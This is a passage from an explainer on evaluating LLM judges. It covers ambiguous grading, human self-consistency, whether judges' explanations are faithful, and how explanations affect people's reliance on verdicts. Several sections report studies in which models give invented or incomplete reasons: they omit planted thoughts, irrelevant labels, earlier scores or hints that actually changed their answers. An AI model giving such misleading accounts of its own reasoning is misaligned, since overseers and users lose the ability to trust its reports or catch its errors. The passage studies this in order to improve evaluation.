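| **Forced choice, majority vote** | Fail, fail, pass | Fail |
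| **Forced choice, shares** | Fail, fail, pass | Pass 1/3, fail 2/3 |
| **Response sets, shares** | All three mark both | Pass 3/3, fail 3/3 |

The shares from response sets don't have to add up to 1, because one person can support both grades. If the judge also marks every acceptable grade, the team can add up the squared differences between the judge's shares and people's shares for each reply, then average the sums over all replies. For the boots, a judge that marks both grades has an error of 0, while one that marks only fail has an error of (1 − 0)² + (1 − 1)² = 1, although it matches the majority vote.

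Forced choice can also lead the team to pick the wrong judge. Suppose 80 of 100 replies have one acceptable grade and the other 20 have two, and Ruth gives all 20 a failing grade when she has to choose.

| | Cautious judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Errors on the 80 clear replies** | 8 | 0 |
| **Verdict on the other 20** | Always fail | Always pass |
| **Agreement with Ruth's forced choices** | 92% | 80% |
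| **Verdicts that Ruth would accept** | 92% | 100% |

The cautious judge wins the usual comparison only because it resolves doubt in the same direction as Ruth.

The harm from choosing a judge by forced-choice agreement depends on the task. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and older commercial models, judges chosen this way did up to 31% worse than judges chosen by comparing response sets. The experiments measured how well a judge decided which outputs to block and how well it estimated the share of outputs with some property. On one task, a forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. However, the human response sets were simulated. The researchers had only people's forced choices and varied their assumption about how often someone who chose one label would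 also have accepted the other. The 31% is also the worst result, and a typical team might see a much smaller drop in performance.

The easiest remedy is to remove the ambiguity, for example by telling raters that a reply fails if it leaves out the cost of postage. If that isn't possible, raters can mark every acceptable grade. For *PairPref* (2026), two annotators selected all the acceptable replies to a request, with separate options for being unsure and for finding no reply acceptable. A team that already has forced choices can collect both a forced choice and all the acceptable answers for a small sample. In the experiments, 100 such items were enough to choose a judge almost as well as with complete response sets.

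If someone marks both grades on every reply, their response sets make every judge look perfect, so the team should report how often people mark both. It should also be strict about what counts as ambiguous. For example, the reply that promised a full refund on a sale coat was wrong regardless of how many people missed the error.

### When one person sets the standard

The shop wants the judge to apply Ruth's standard, so disagreement between Ruth and her colleagues doesn't make it acceptable for the judge to disagree with her. Suppose the team adds a criterion about friendliness, and Dev agrees with Ruth on 65% of replies while the judge agrees with her on 70%. The judge is a better substitute for Ruth than Dev is, but she would still reject 30 of every 100 verdicts that Tom sees.

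Ruth's own inconsistency does limit the judge. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI responses and judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. This rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. These rates are rough because so few people took part, but no judge could have matched both sets of answers closely.

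It is tempting to treat 68% as the most that a judge could achieve, but the limit may be higher. Suppose Ruth has a settled opinion on every reply and records it 80% of the time, with unrelated slips on each occasion. She will match her own earlier grades 68% of the time, by the same sum as for two people above, while a judge that always knew her settled opinion would match a single set of her grades 80% of the time. If instead she is certain about 36% of replies and tosses a coin for the rest, she will also match herself 68% of the time, but then no judge can expect to do better than 68%. In general, for pass or fail grades, if r is the share of grades she repeats, the best possible agreement lies between

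r and (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

If Ruth regraded her 100 replies after a month and repeated 92% of her grades, the limit on a judge's agreement with her would be between 92% and 96%. The judge's 85% would then be at least 7 points below that limit. This estimate holds only if she used the same criterion both times, because a grade that changes with her criterion isn't a slip. People's criteria often change while they grade.

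LLM judges do not yet seem to match individuals' choices closely. In the PERSONAJUDGE study (He et al.), people chose one of two replies or neither. An ordinary judge matched their choices 45% of the time for harmlessness and 50% for helpfulness. The study's recommended way of personalising the judge raised this to 58% and 56%. But averaged over all the set-ups tested, personalised judges did no better than guessing each person's most common answer.

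The personalised judges had still learned something about individuals. On items where a person disagreed with the majority, they predicted that person's answer correctly about 36% of the time, while a judge that always predicted the majority would score 0%. People who often disagreed with the majority were harder to match. The study used models that are now old. Nobody regraded any items, so it's unclear how much of the gap the annotators' own inconsistency explains.

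*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) gives similar results for personalised research reports. Four LLM judges had the same background material as each user, along with six examples, and tried to predict which parts of the reports the user would dislike. They did no better than always guessing the more common answer.

One experiment could settle much of this. Several people would grade a few hundred replies twice, a month apart, without seeing their earlier grades. Each time they would choose one grade and mark any others they would accept. The researchers would then clarify the criterion and have everyone grade the replies again. If most disagreements came from slips that people didn't repeat, a majority vote would be a good standard, as long as the human baseline was matched. If most disappeared when the criterion became clearer, teams should spend money on writing criteria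 before hiring more raters. But if people were consistent with themselves and still disagreed with each other, the majority would be just one more opinion, and Ruth would learn little from a judge's agreement with it.

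## Whether a judge's explanation gives its real reasons

Better labels show whether a verdict is right, but not why the judge gave it. The judge's explanation for passing the reply about the sale coat was that it answered the question and gave the correct time limit. Both points were true, but they may have had nothing to do with the verdict. The judge may have passed the reply because it was polite and generated those reasons afterward. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the verdict. Tom can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by comparing it with the reply, because that only shows whether it describes the reply accurately.

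### Reasoning, summaries and justifications

A language model generates each word from the prompt and the words already written. A judge's explanation can therefore influence its verdict only if the explanation comes first.

Even when a judge writes its reasoning before its verdict, the reasoning may not have caused the verdict. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from a prompt to an answer. In faithful reasoning, the relevant information passes from the prompt into the reasoning and then into the answer. But the model can also answer directly from the prompt, which it still has when it writes the answer. For example, a judge could write three careful sentences about the refund policy and then pass the reply because it is long.

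With many commercial models, Tom wouldn't see this reasoning. Anthropic shows users only a summary of Claude's reasoning, and many of its models return no summary by default. According to an earlier page of its documentation, *extended thinking*, a different model writes the summary. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* also describes summaries for models such as o3. EvalAssist's users read a summary too, but there the judge summarizes its own assessment. Even an accurate summary can omit the remark that decided the verdict.

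Developers can unintentionally get an after-the-fact justification instead of the judge's real reasons. If the prompt asks for a verdict and then a reason, a judge with no separate reasoning step has to give its verdict before it writes any explanation. Asking for the reason in a later turn doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI's system discards the reasoning of models like o3 after each turn, so if someone then asks why a reply passed, the model has to reconstruct a reason from the rest of the conversation.

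Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, showed that a model's later justification can depart far from its reasoning. They asked three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which included Einstein over 99% of the time. They then planted a thought at the start of the model's reasoning. In one version, the thought was to avoid Einstein out of hatred for humans, and in another it was to avoid him because pseudoscientists had misused his name. The expected item then appeared in only 7% to 44% of lists, so the reasoning influenced the answers.

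When the researchers asked why the item was missing, the models mentioned the hateful thought in 1% to 18% of cases and the milder one in 14% to 71%. Otherwise they usually invented a respectable reason, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. The researchers seem to have asked this even when the item was still on the list, which would make the rates look too low. But the item was still there in at most 14% of cases for the two Qwen models, so this can't explain most of the answers that left the thought out.

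### Labels that change the verdict

A similar method works for judges. Researchers add something irrelevant to the prompt, check whether it changes the verdict, and see whether the explanation mentions it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six judges choose the better text in 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They gave the two texts in each pair invented labels, such as dates of 1950 and 2025, and then swapped the labels. The judges had to choose first and then briefly give a reason.

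These are the results for the stories. The shift is the percentage-point change in how often the judge picked the first story when the labels were swapped.

| Judge | Shift towards "2025" | Explanations that mention the date | Shift towards "educated" author | Explanations that mention education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
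| **Gemma 3 27B** | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| **Qwen3 235B** | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| **Claude 3 Haiku** | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| **Llama 3 70B** | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

A faithful judge needs to mention the date only when it affects the verdict. If swapping the dates changes the choice on at least 71 of 100 pairs, then at least 71% of the explanations should mention the date. Claude 3 Haiku's explanations never did. By this standard, every judge in the table left out the label in many cases where it mattered.

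The judges mentioned labels in an average of 10% of explanations for factual questions, compared with 2% for stories. On factual questions, Qwen mentioned the date in 57% of its explanations, with a shift of 32 points, so its explanations may have been largely faithful. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), an earlier study of two judges, found no mention of any label in any condition. All these models are now old.

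Mentioning a label doesn't show that the judge used it, either. On factual questions, Qwen mentioned the author's supposed ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, but swapping the ethnicities hardly changed its choices. Zhao and colleagues also distinguish noticing a cue from using it. In their study of judges that favoured answers with citations, newer models such as GPT-5.5 often mentioned the citations even when they declared a tie.

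### Keeping the verdict constant

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, also tested whether labels change a judge's explanation when its verdict stays the same. Five small open models each compared 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries in a pair, so they differed mainly in wording. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

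| Condition | What the judge saw |
|---|---|
| **Blind** | No labels |
| **True** | Summary 1 labelled as a language model's, summary 2 as an older program's |
| **Flipped** | The same labels the other way round |
| **Placebo** | Credible-looking badges that carried no information |
| **Reveal-after** | Flipped labels, then the true ones |

Even the "true" labels are partly fictional here, since a language model wrote both summaries. To measure how far verdicts follow the labels, the researchers compare each condition with the blind one and compute

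label-following = movement towards the favoured summary / all movement

where movement is any increase in the share of verdicts for summary 1, for summary 2 or for a tie. The favoured summary is the one labelled as a language model's. Without labels, Gemma preferred summary 1 on 540 pairs. With true labels it did so on all 1,000, so all the movement was towards the favoured summary and the score is 1.

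The researchers gave the judges three kinds of prompt. The ordinary prompt asked for a verdict and a short explanation. The second added four criteria: accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The third, Proof-Before-Preference, had the judge write notes on each criterion with supporting passages. It then locked the notes and had the judge score the summaries using only those notes. The figures below show how many times out of 1,000 the judges preferred summary 1 with the ordinary prompt.

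| Judge | Blind | True labels | Flipped labels | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 2 9B** | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| **Mistral 7B** | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Qwen2.5 7B** | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| **Zephyr 7B** | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

With true labels, all five judges score 1 for label-following, which the researchers interpret as strong anchoring. But no judge switched to summary 2 when the labels were swapped, as a judge that followed them should have. By Marioriyad and colleagues' measure, the swap shifted Gemma's choices by 20 points, Llama's by 10 and the others' not at all. Adding labels changed the verdicts, but mostly not in the direction the labels indicated. The reason is unclear, since the researchers say they randomised the order of the summaries. When the two summaries were identical, the judges declared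 a tie about 98% of the time despite the labels.

The prompts made a bigger difference. The ordinary judges could declare ties but never did on the 1,000 pairs, so they gave reasons for preferring one of two summaries that people could hardly tell apart. With the other prompts, the judges declared the following numbers of ties.

| Judge | Listed criteria, blind | Listed criteria, true labels | Proof first, blind | Proof first, true labels |
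|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 2 9B** | 840 | 215 | 937 | 925 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 804 | 198 | 924 | 920 |
| **Mistral 7B** | 710 | 76 | 824 | 825 |
| **Qwen2.5 7B** | 728 | 103 | 885 | 872 |
| **Zephyr 7B** | 735 | 128 | 897 | 895 |

Listing criteria helped only until the judges saw the labels. When judges had to give proof first, the labels hardly affected their verdicts. These judges changed their verdicts in only 5% (Llama) to 22% (Gemma) of cases when the researchers corrected flipped labels, compared with 76% to 85% under the other two prompts. However, a tie was nearly always the right answer in this experiment, so a judge that was merely reluctant to choose would do just as well. The study doesn't show whether proof-first judges still recognise a summary that is really better.

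The researchers took the pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict with and without labels, and used embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) to measure how much the judge's explanation changed. They report large changes for every judge, from 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale where 0 means identical. But two unrelated texts would score about 0.5 on this scale, so these scores would mean that the explanations had nearly opposite meanings. That is implausible, and the figures may be something else, such as the share of explanations that changed noticeably. The researchers also did not control for how much an explanation changes after any small edit to the prompt.

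They also measured how often an explanation was closer in meaning to a description of the favoured label than to a description of the other label. This happened about 43% of the time for Mistral, 25% to 35% for Llama and at most 10% for the rest, so the explanations didn't usually lean towards the favoured label. The experiment is good evidence that small judges' verdicts are unstable when two texts are similar in quality, but weak evidence about whether their explanations give their real reasons.

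In a final test, the researchers padded one summary or made its tone more confident. Proof-first judges moved towards the altered summary by at most 2 percentage points, ordinary judges by 4 to 11, and judges with listed criteria by 8 to 14. The explanations often reflected the change, for example by describing padding as detail. If the judge preferred the padded summary because it seemed more detailed, such an explanation is faithful even though the judgement is flawed.

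### Judges that see an earlier score

Labels like these are rare in practice, but earlier grades are common. If the shop's chatbot rewrites a failed reply, the judge may see the old grade when it marks the new version. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* used about 192,000 calls to test how eight judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew that score at random, always below the pass mark of 4.

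| Judge | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| **Claude 4.5 Sonnet** | −0.71 |
| **GPT-4.1** | −0.41 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | −0.27 |
| **Llama 3.2 3B** | −0.25 |
| **Qwen2.5 7B** | −0.23 |
| **Gemma 2 9B** | −0.07 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | −0.03 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | −0.01 |

Only the last of these could easily be chance. Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14. In a closer look at one text, GPT-4.1's score fell from 5.00 to an average of 4.36, almost regardless of whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The score may have fallen because the judge was told that the text had failed before, rather than because of the earlier number.

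The researchers also used 441 marketing messages that people had labelled for compliance. GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of another model's mistakes when it judged the messages without seeing that model's labels, but only 11% when it saw them. Telling it to ignore earlier grades prevented a loss of accuracy on messages the other model had labelled correctly, but didn't reduce the shift in scores on a separate text. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased that shift from 0.43 to 0.63 points.

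Every judge in the scoring experiment wrote a rationale after its score, but the paper doesn't report whether the rationales mentioned the earlier score in the prompt. This is another reason to keep old grades out of the prompt rather than rely on Tom to spot their influence in an explanation.

### How often reasoning models disclose a hint

Research on reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer, gives some idea of how often a judge would mention an earlier grade. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

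Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 open models and hints that pointed to wrong answers. Models switched to the hinted answer in about 10,000 cases and acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 70% of them, with rates from 40% to 90% for individual models. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 75%, nearly twice the earlier figure, probably because Young's hints were more explicit and he counted acknowledgements more generously. Classifying the same cases a second way gave 83% overall, so these figures are imprecise.

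Models were most likely to disclose a hint when it was presented as coming from a stolen answer key (79%) and least likely when it was presented as their own answer from an earlier conversation (36%). The earlier-answer hint is the one most similar to an old grade in a judge's prompt.

The explanation Tom sees could be less informative than the judge's reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) checked models' reasoning and visible answers for words related to a hint. In cases where the hint influenced the model's answer, only the reasoning contained such words 55% of the time, both did 32% of the time, and neither did 12% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the reasoning contained them in 93% of these cases and the visible answer in 0%. Some answers may have been too short to give any reasons, since the prompt only asked the model to choose an option. Keyword counts are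 also rough, because a word like "source" or "evaluation" can appear without any reference to the hint.

### Explanations that readers can check

People don't seem to notice unfaithful explanations when they see them one at a time. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing a headline with an AI assistant's help. Some of the assistant's suggestions came with ordinary explanations, and others with explanations the researchers had told the model to make false. Average trust was close to 4 out of 5 for both kinds, with no measurable difference. When people ranked the responses side by side, they trusted the false explanations less. Nobody had checked that the ordinary explanations were faithful, and the study measured stated trust, not whether people followed the advice. The finding may still apply to Tom, because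 he also sees one explanation at a time.

A designer could argue that an explanation can help users find an error even if it doesn't give the judge's real reason. Suppose the judge's explanation for failing a reply is that it "promises 60 days, but the policy allows 30". A user can check both numbers. If they differ, the reply is wrong, even if the judge really failed it for being rude.

This is a good answer when the explanation makes a specific claim, Tom can check it, and the claim is enough to decide the verdict. "The reply is clear and helpful overall" makes no specific claim. A quotation from the refund policy is useful only if Tom has the policy, since the judge could have misquoted it. The third condition is much easier to meet when the verdict is a fail than when it is a pass. One wrong number is enough to fail a reply, but no quotation can show that a reply contains no errors, as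 in the sale coat example.

Faithfulness also matters when someone uses an explanation to predict or change what the judge will do next. If Ruth reads that the judge failed a reply for a missing time limit, she may clarify the rule about time limits. If the real cause was the reply's length, the judge will keep failing short replies. Quoting a rule is weak evidence that the judge applied it. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) had seven open models name the legal authority behind their verdicts, and the models named the right one in 67% to 100% of cases. But when the researchers replaced that authority with an unrelated one, the verdict changed in at most 22% of cases on one benchmark, and in 30% to 77% on the others.

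### Testing one judge

Ruth can run a similar test on the shop's judge without seeing its hidden reasoning. She takes 50 replies that the judge failed, corrects only the faults it named, and has it grade them again. She also makes an equally small but harmless edit to each original reply, since some verdicts may change after any edit. Then

dependence = share of verdicts that change after correcting the stated faults − share that change after the harmless edits

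If 35 verdicts change after the corrections and 5 after the harmless edits, dependence is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60, so the stated faults mattered in many cases, though perhaps not all. For replies that passed, she damages whatever the explanation praised. The judge praised the time limit in the reply about the coat, so she changes "30 days" to "60 days". If the reply still passes, the correct time limit wasn't needed for the verdict.

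She also has to change things the explanations never mention, such as the length of a reply or an earlier grade in the prompt. If changing one of these regularly reverses the verdict, the explanations are leaving out a real cause. This part of the test covers only the causes she thinks of.

The broader test in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) is whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answer to a changed question. Dev could read a reply and its verdict, then predict the judge's verdict on an edited version of the reply. He would see the explanation for only half the replies. If the explanations don't improve his predictions, they reveal little about how the judge decides, and the team should present them to Tom only as suggestions of what to check.

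## Whether explanations help users tell right verdicts from wrong

An explanation could help users even if it doesn't give the judge's real reasons. It helps if they accept more of the right verdicts and fewer of the wrong ones after reading it. Researchers have to count right and wrong verdicts separately, because when a judge is usually right, anything that makes users more trusting also makes them more accurate overall, even if they catch fewer of its mistakes.

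### Measuring the effect

Suppose Tom grades 100 replies, sees the judge's verdict on each, and then gives a final grade. The judge is right on 85 of them, according to Ruth's grades.

| Judge's verdict | Tom's first grade | Replies | Final grades that match the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right** | Right | 65 | 65 |
| **Right** | Wrong | 20 | 15 |
| **Wrong** | Wrong | 5 | 5 |
| **Wrong** | Right | 10 | 6 |

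Tom accepts 80 of the 85 right verdicts (94%) and 11 of the 15 wrong ones (73%). These acceptance rates are easy to collect, but they include 70 replies on which he had already given the same grade as the judge. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, leave such cases out because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. They use two ratios for the rest:

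relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Tom's ratios are 15/20 = 0.75 and 4/10 = 0.40. His final grades are right on 84 replies, up from 75, though he would have got 85 right by accepting every verdict. If both ratios had been 1, he would have got 95 right.

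Suppose the team then adds explanations that make Tom trust the judge more. He corrects 18 of his 20 mistakes but keeps only 2 of the 10 right grades that the judge disputes. His ratios are now 0.90 and 0.20, and 85 of his final grades are right. Researchers who measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanations helped, although Tom now catches half as many of the judge's mistakes.

Something similar may have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers warn against taking the gain as evidence that people could tell right advice from wrong.

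Later experiments, including *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), have adopted Schemmer and colleagues' ratios. The two ratios can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people corrected more of their own mistakes when explanations included examples than when the explanations only pointed to features of the case, but they also gave up more right answers when the AI was wrong.

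### Earlier experiments

The evidence from before LLM judges is mixed. Schemmer and colleagues list five studies that together tested ten explanation designs. Three designs improved appropriate reliance, three made it worse and four had no effect. One of the negative results came from Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), who found that explanations made people agree with an AI system more often whether or not it was right.

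Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) suggested that people skip an explanation if checking it takes more work than it saves, so explanations reduce over-reliance only when they make checking easy enough. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* argues that explanations rarely help because they rarely let people verify the answer.

Si and colleagues (2024) had people check facts using text from language models, with 16 people in each condition. Explanations made people rely more on the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones, while retrieved passages did not cause over-reliance. Arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more right answers.

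### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) is the closest test of Tom's situation. It studies an LLM judge that grades the factual accuracy of sentences written by another model.

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users. Three trained raters had labelled each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct. The LLM judge splits a sentence into factual claims and searches the web for evidence. It then selects word-for-word quotations, explains what they imply for each claim and rates the sentence accurate or inaccurate. The researchers ran the judge 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the majority rating. The judge's confidence is the share of the remaining runs that gave that rating. This confidence matched the judge's accuracy fairly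 well.

The judge was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Crowdworkers who did their own research were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of the five or six people who rated each sentence was right on 80.6%. People did better than the judge only where its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences with a confidence of 0.62 or less, the judge was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. The researchers therefore kept the judge's rating on the other sentences and used the human majority on these. The expected gain is

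share sent to people × (people's accuracy − judge's accuracy on that share)

which here is 280/1,918 × (0.713 − 0.605) = 0.016. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%, with people rating only 15% of the sentences. The researchers chose the threshold on the same sentences, so the gain on new ones might be slightly smaller. A shop should set its threshold on a separate sample, as Jung and colleagues' procedure does.

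Next, the researchers had ten groups of about 72 crowdworkers rate these difficult sentences. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different parts of the judge's output. The table shows six of the ten groups.

| What people saw | Accuracy on all 280 | Where the judge was right | Where the judge was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing from the judge** | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| **Search results** | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
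| **Search results and selected quotations** | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| **Quotations, reasoning and ratings** | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| **The same, plus the judge's confidence** | No clear change | 84% | Clearly worse |
| **Two opposing cases** | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row.) Quotations helped people when the judge was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the judge's reasoning and ratings helped even more when it was right, but when it was wrong, people were correct less than half the time. The other four displays showed the rating alone, the rating with the judge's confidence, the reasoning alone, or the reasoning with the judge's confidence. All four helped when the judge was right. When it was wrong, people were less accurate with all four, but only the rating with confidence did measurable harm.

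The harm from the fuller displays is well established, but the overall advantage of quotations is less certain. Only one of nine comparisons showed a measurable gain in accuracy across the 280 sentences, and that gain came from quotations. The difference between quotations and most of the other displays could be due to chance.

The best display also depends on how often the judge is right. Suppose people reacted in the same way to a batch of sentences on which the judge was right 85% of the time. They would be right on about 70% of the sentences unaided, 77% with quotations, and 80% with quotations, reasoning and ratings. The fuller display works better than quotations alone once the judge is right more than about 74% of the time. But accepting every rating would give 85%, so having people review that batch would lower accuracy. It makes more sense to send Tom the judge's low-confidence verdicts,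 and on those he would probably do better with evidence than with the judge's opinion.

### Practice

Jain and colleagues got their best result by combining the two ideas. They collected more ratings from people who saw quotations, enough for a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%.

Some of the rise from 89.3% without the evidence to 91.3% with it may come from practice, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. The unaided ratings came from an earlier round, and people who had taken part in earlier rounds could join the later one.

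A third round supports this. The crowdworkers had by then become much better at the task, and unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Combining the judge with unaided people gave 90.3% accuracy, and combining it with people who saw quotations gave 90.5%. The full display, with reasoning, ratings and confidence, reduced individual accuracy on the 280 sentences to 70.0%, from 74.1% without help.

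Experienced raters may have learned to find good evidence on their own, or the weaker raters may have dropped out. Either way, a display that helps a rater in the first month may be useless by the sixth, so the team should retest it periodically.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why raters followed wrong ratings. The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right. With the bonus, unaided raters did better on sentences the judge had got wrong, but those who saw the judge's reasoning and ratings were still badly misled.

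### Explanations and sources

A larger experiment tested the effects of explanations and sources separately. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An AI assistant answered every question, half of them correctly. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to websites, some with both and some with neither.

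| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| **Explanation** | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| **Links** | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| **Explanation and links** | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When answers were shown alone, people agreed with wrong ones more than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement by 11 points when the answer was right and by about 5 when it was wrong. Adding links to sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. But when people saw both links and an explanation, they agreed with wrong answers almost as often as when they saw the answer alone. Adding an explanation to a judge's verdict that already has links may therefore remove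 much of the links' benefit.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When the assistant was wrong and offered links, people who clicked still usually got the wrong answer. They were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who didn't click and about 20% without links. The people who clicked may simply have been more careful to begin with.

People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it didn't. In one contradictory explanation, the assistant claimed that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three explanations had contradictions, so part of the difference could come from the questions themselves.

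### Arguments for and against

If an argument for a verdict persuades people too easily, the judge could also give the argument against it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They chose high-school graduates, who knew enough maths and science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight of an AI system's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

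Of five groups of 25 people, one saw only the answer. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was right, and arguments for and against it. The main measure was false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
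| **Answer only** | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| **Full reasoning** | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| **Summary of reasoning** | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| **Argument for** | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| **Arguments for and against** | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

People who saw arguments for both sides had the lowest false trust and accepted the fewest wrong answers. People who saw only the answer had the highest false trust, which contradicts Palod and colleagues' conclusion that the full reasoning and the one-sided argument increased false trust compared with the answer alone. All four kinds of explanation widened the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers, and the gap was as large with the full reasoning as with arguments for both sides. Palod and colleagues nevertheless conclude that only arguments for both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong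 ones.

The experiment is also too small to rank the explanations. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so a difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 13 points. The true margin is wider because each person gave several judgements. Full reasoning and the one-sided argument each raised acceptance of right answers by slightly more than 13 points, but the differences in acceptance of wrong answers were all well below that. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for these comparisons.

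In Jain and colleagues' experiment, raters did no better with two opposing arguments than without help. However, they had twice as much text to read as with any other display, and the researchers hadn't trained the model to argue both sides, so a better version might work. Showing arguments for and against is promising, but the evidence so far is inconsistent.

How helpful people find an explanation is a poor guide to whether it helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people found the one-sided argument helpful most often, in 83% of cases. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% of them correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. EvalAssist's designers asked users how helpful its explanations were, but those ratings may not show whether the explanations helped users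 judge correctly.

### Warnings

A designer can also keep the explanation and add something to make people more careful. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test, read GPT-4o's advice and answer again. The advice was right about half the time and always came with a supporting argument. One group saw a reminder below the advice to verify the information. Another saw highlights on the words the model had generated with the least certainty. A third saw the argument without the final answer and had to work out which option it supported.

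| Addition to the advice | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| **Reminder to verify** | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| **Highlighted uncertain words** | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| **Answer left out** | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

The table counts only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice. The ratio is the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice, so a person who followed both at the same rate would score 1.

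All three additions made people reject more wrong advice. The highlights and the missing answer also seemed to make them reject more right advice, though that could be due to chance. Only the reminder measurably improved the ratio. This is surprising because the same sentence appeared under every piece of advice, so it gave no clue about which advice was wrong.

The reminder's effect on the logic questions may not hold up. Bo and colleagues also had people estimate the number of beans in a jar, and they counted reliance in three ways, which makes 12 comparisons of the ratio in total. Only this effect was statistically significant (p = 0.04), and one such result in 12 could easily arise by chance. The warning in the cell-image experiment hardly reduced errors either. Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing a warning that never changes, which is a serious problem for someone like Tom,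 who would see it hundreds of times a week.

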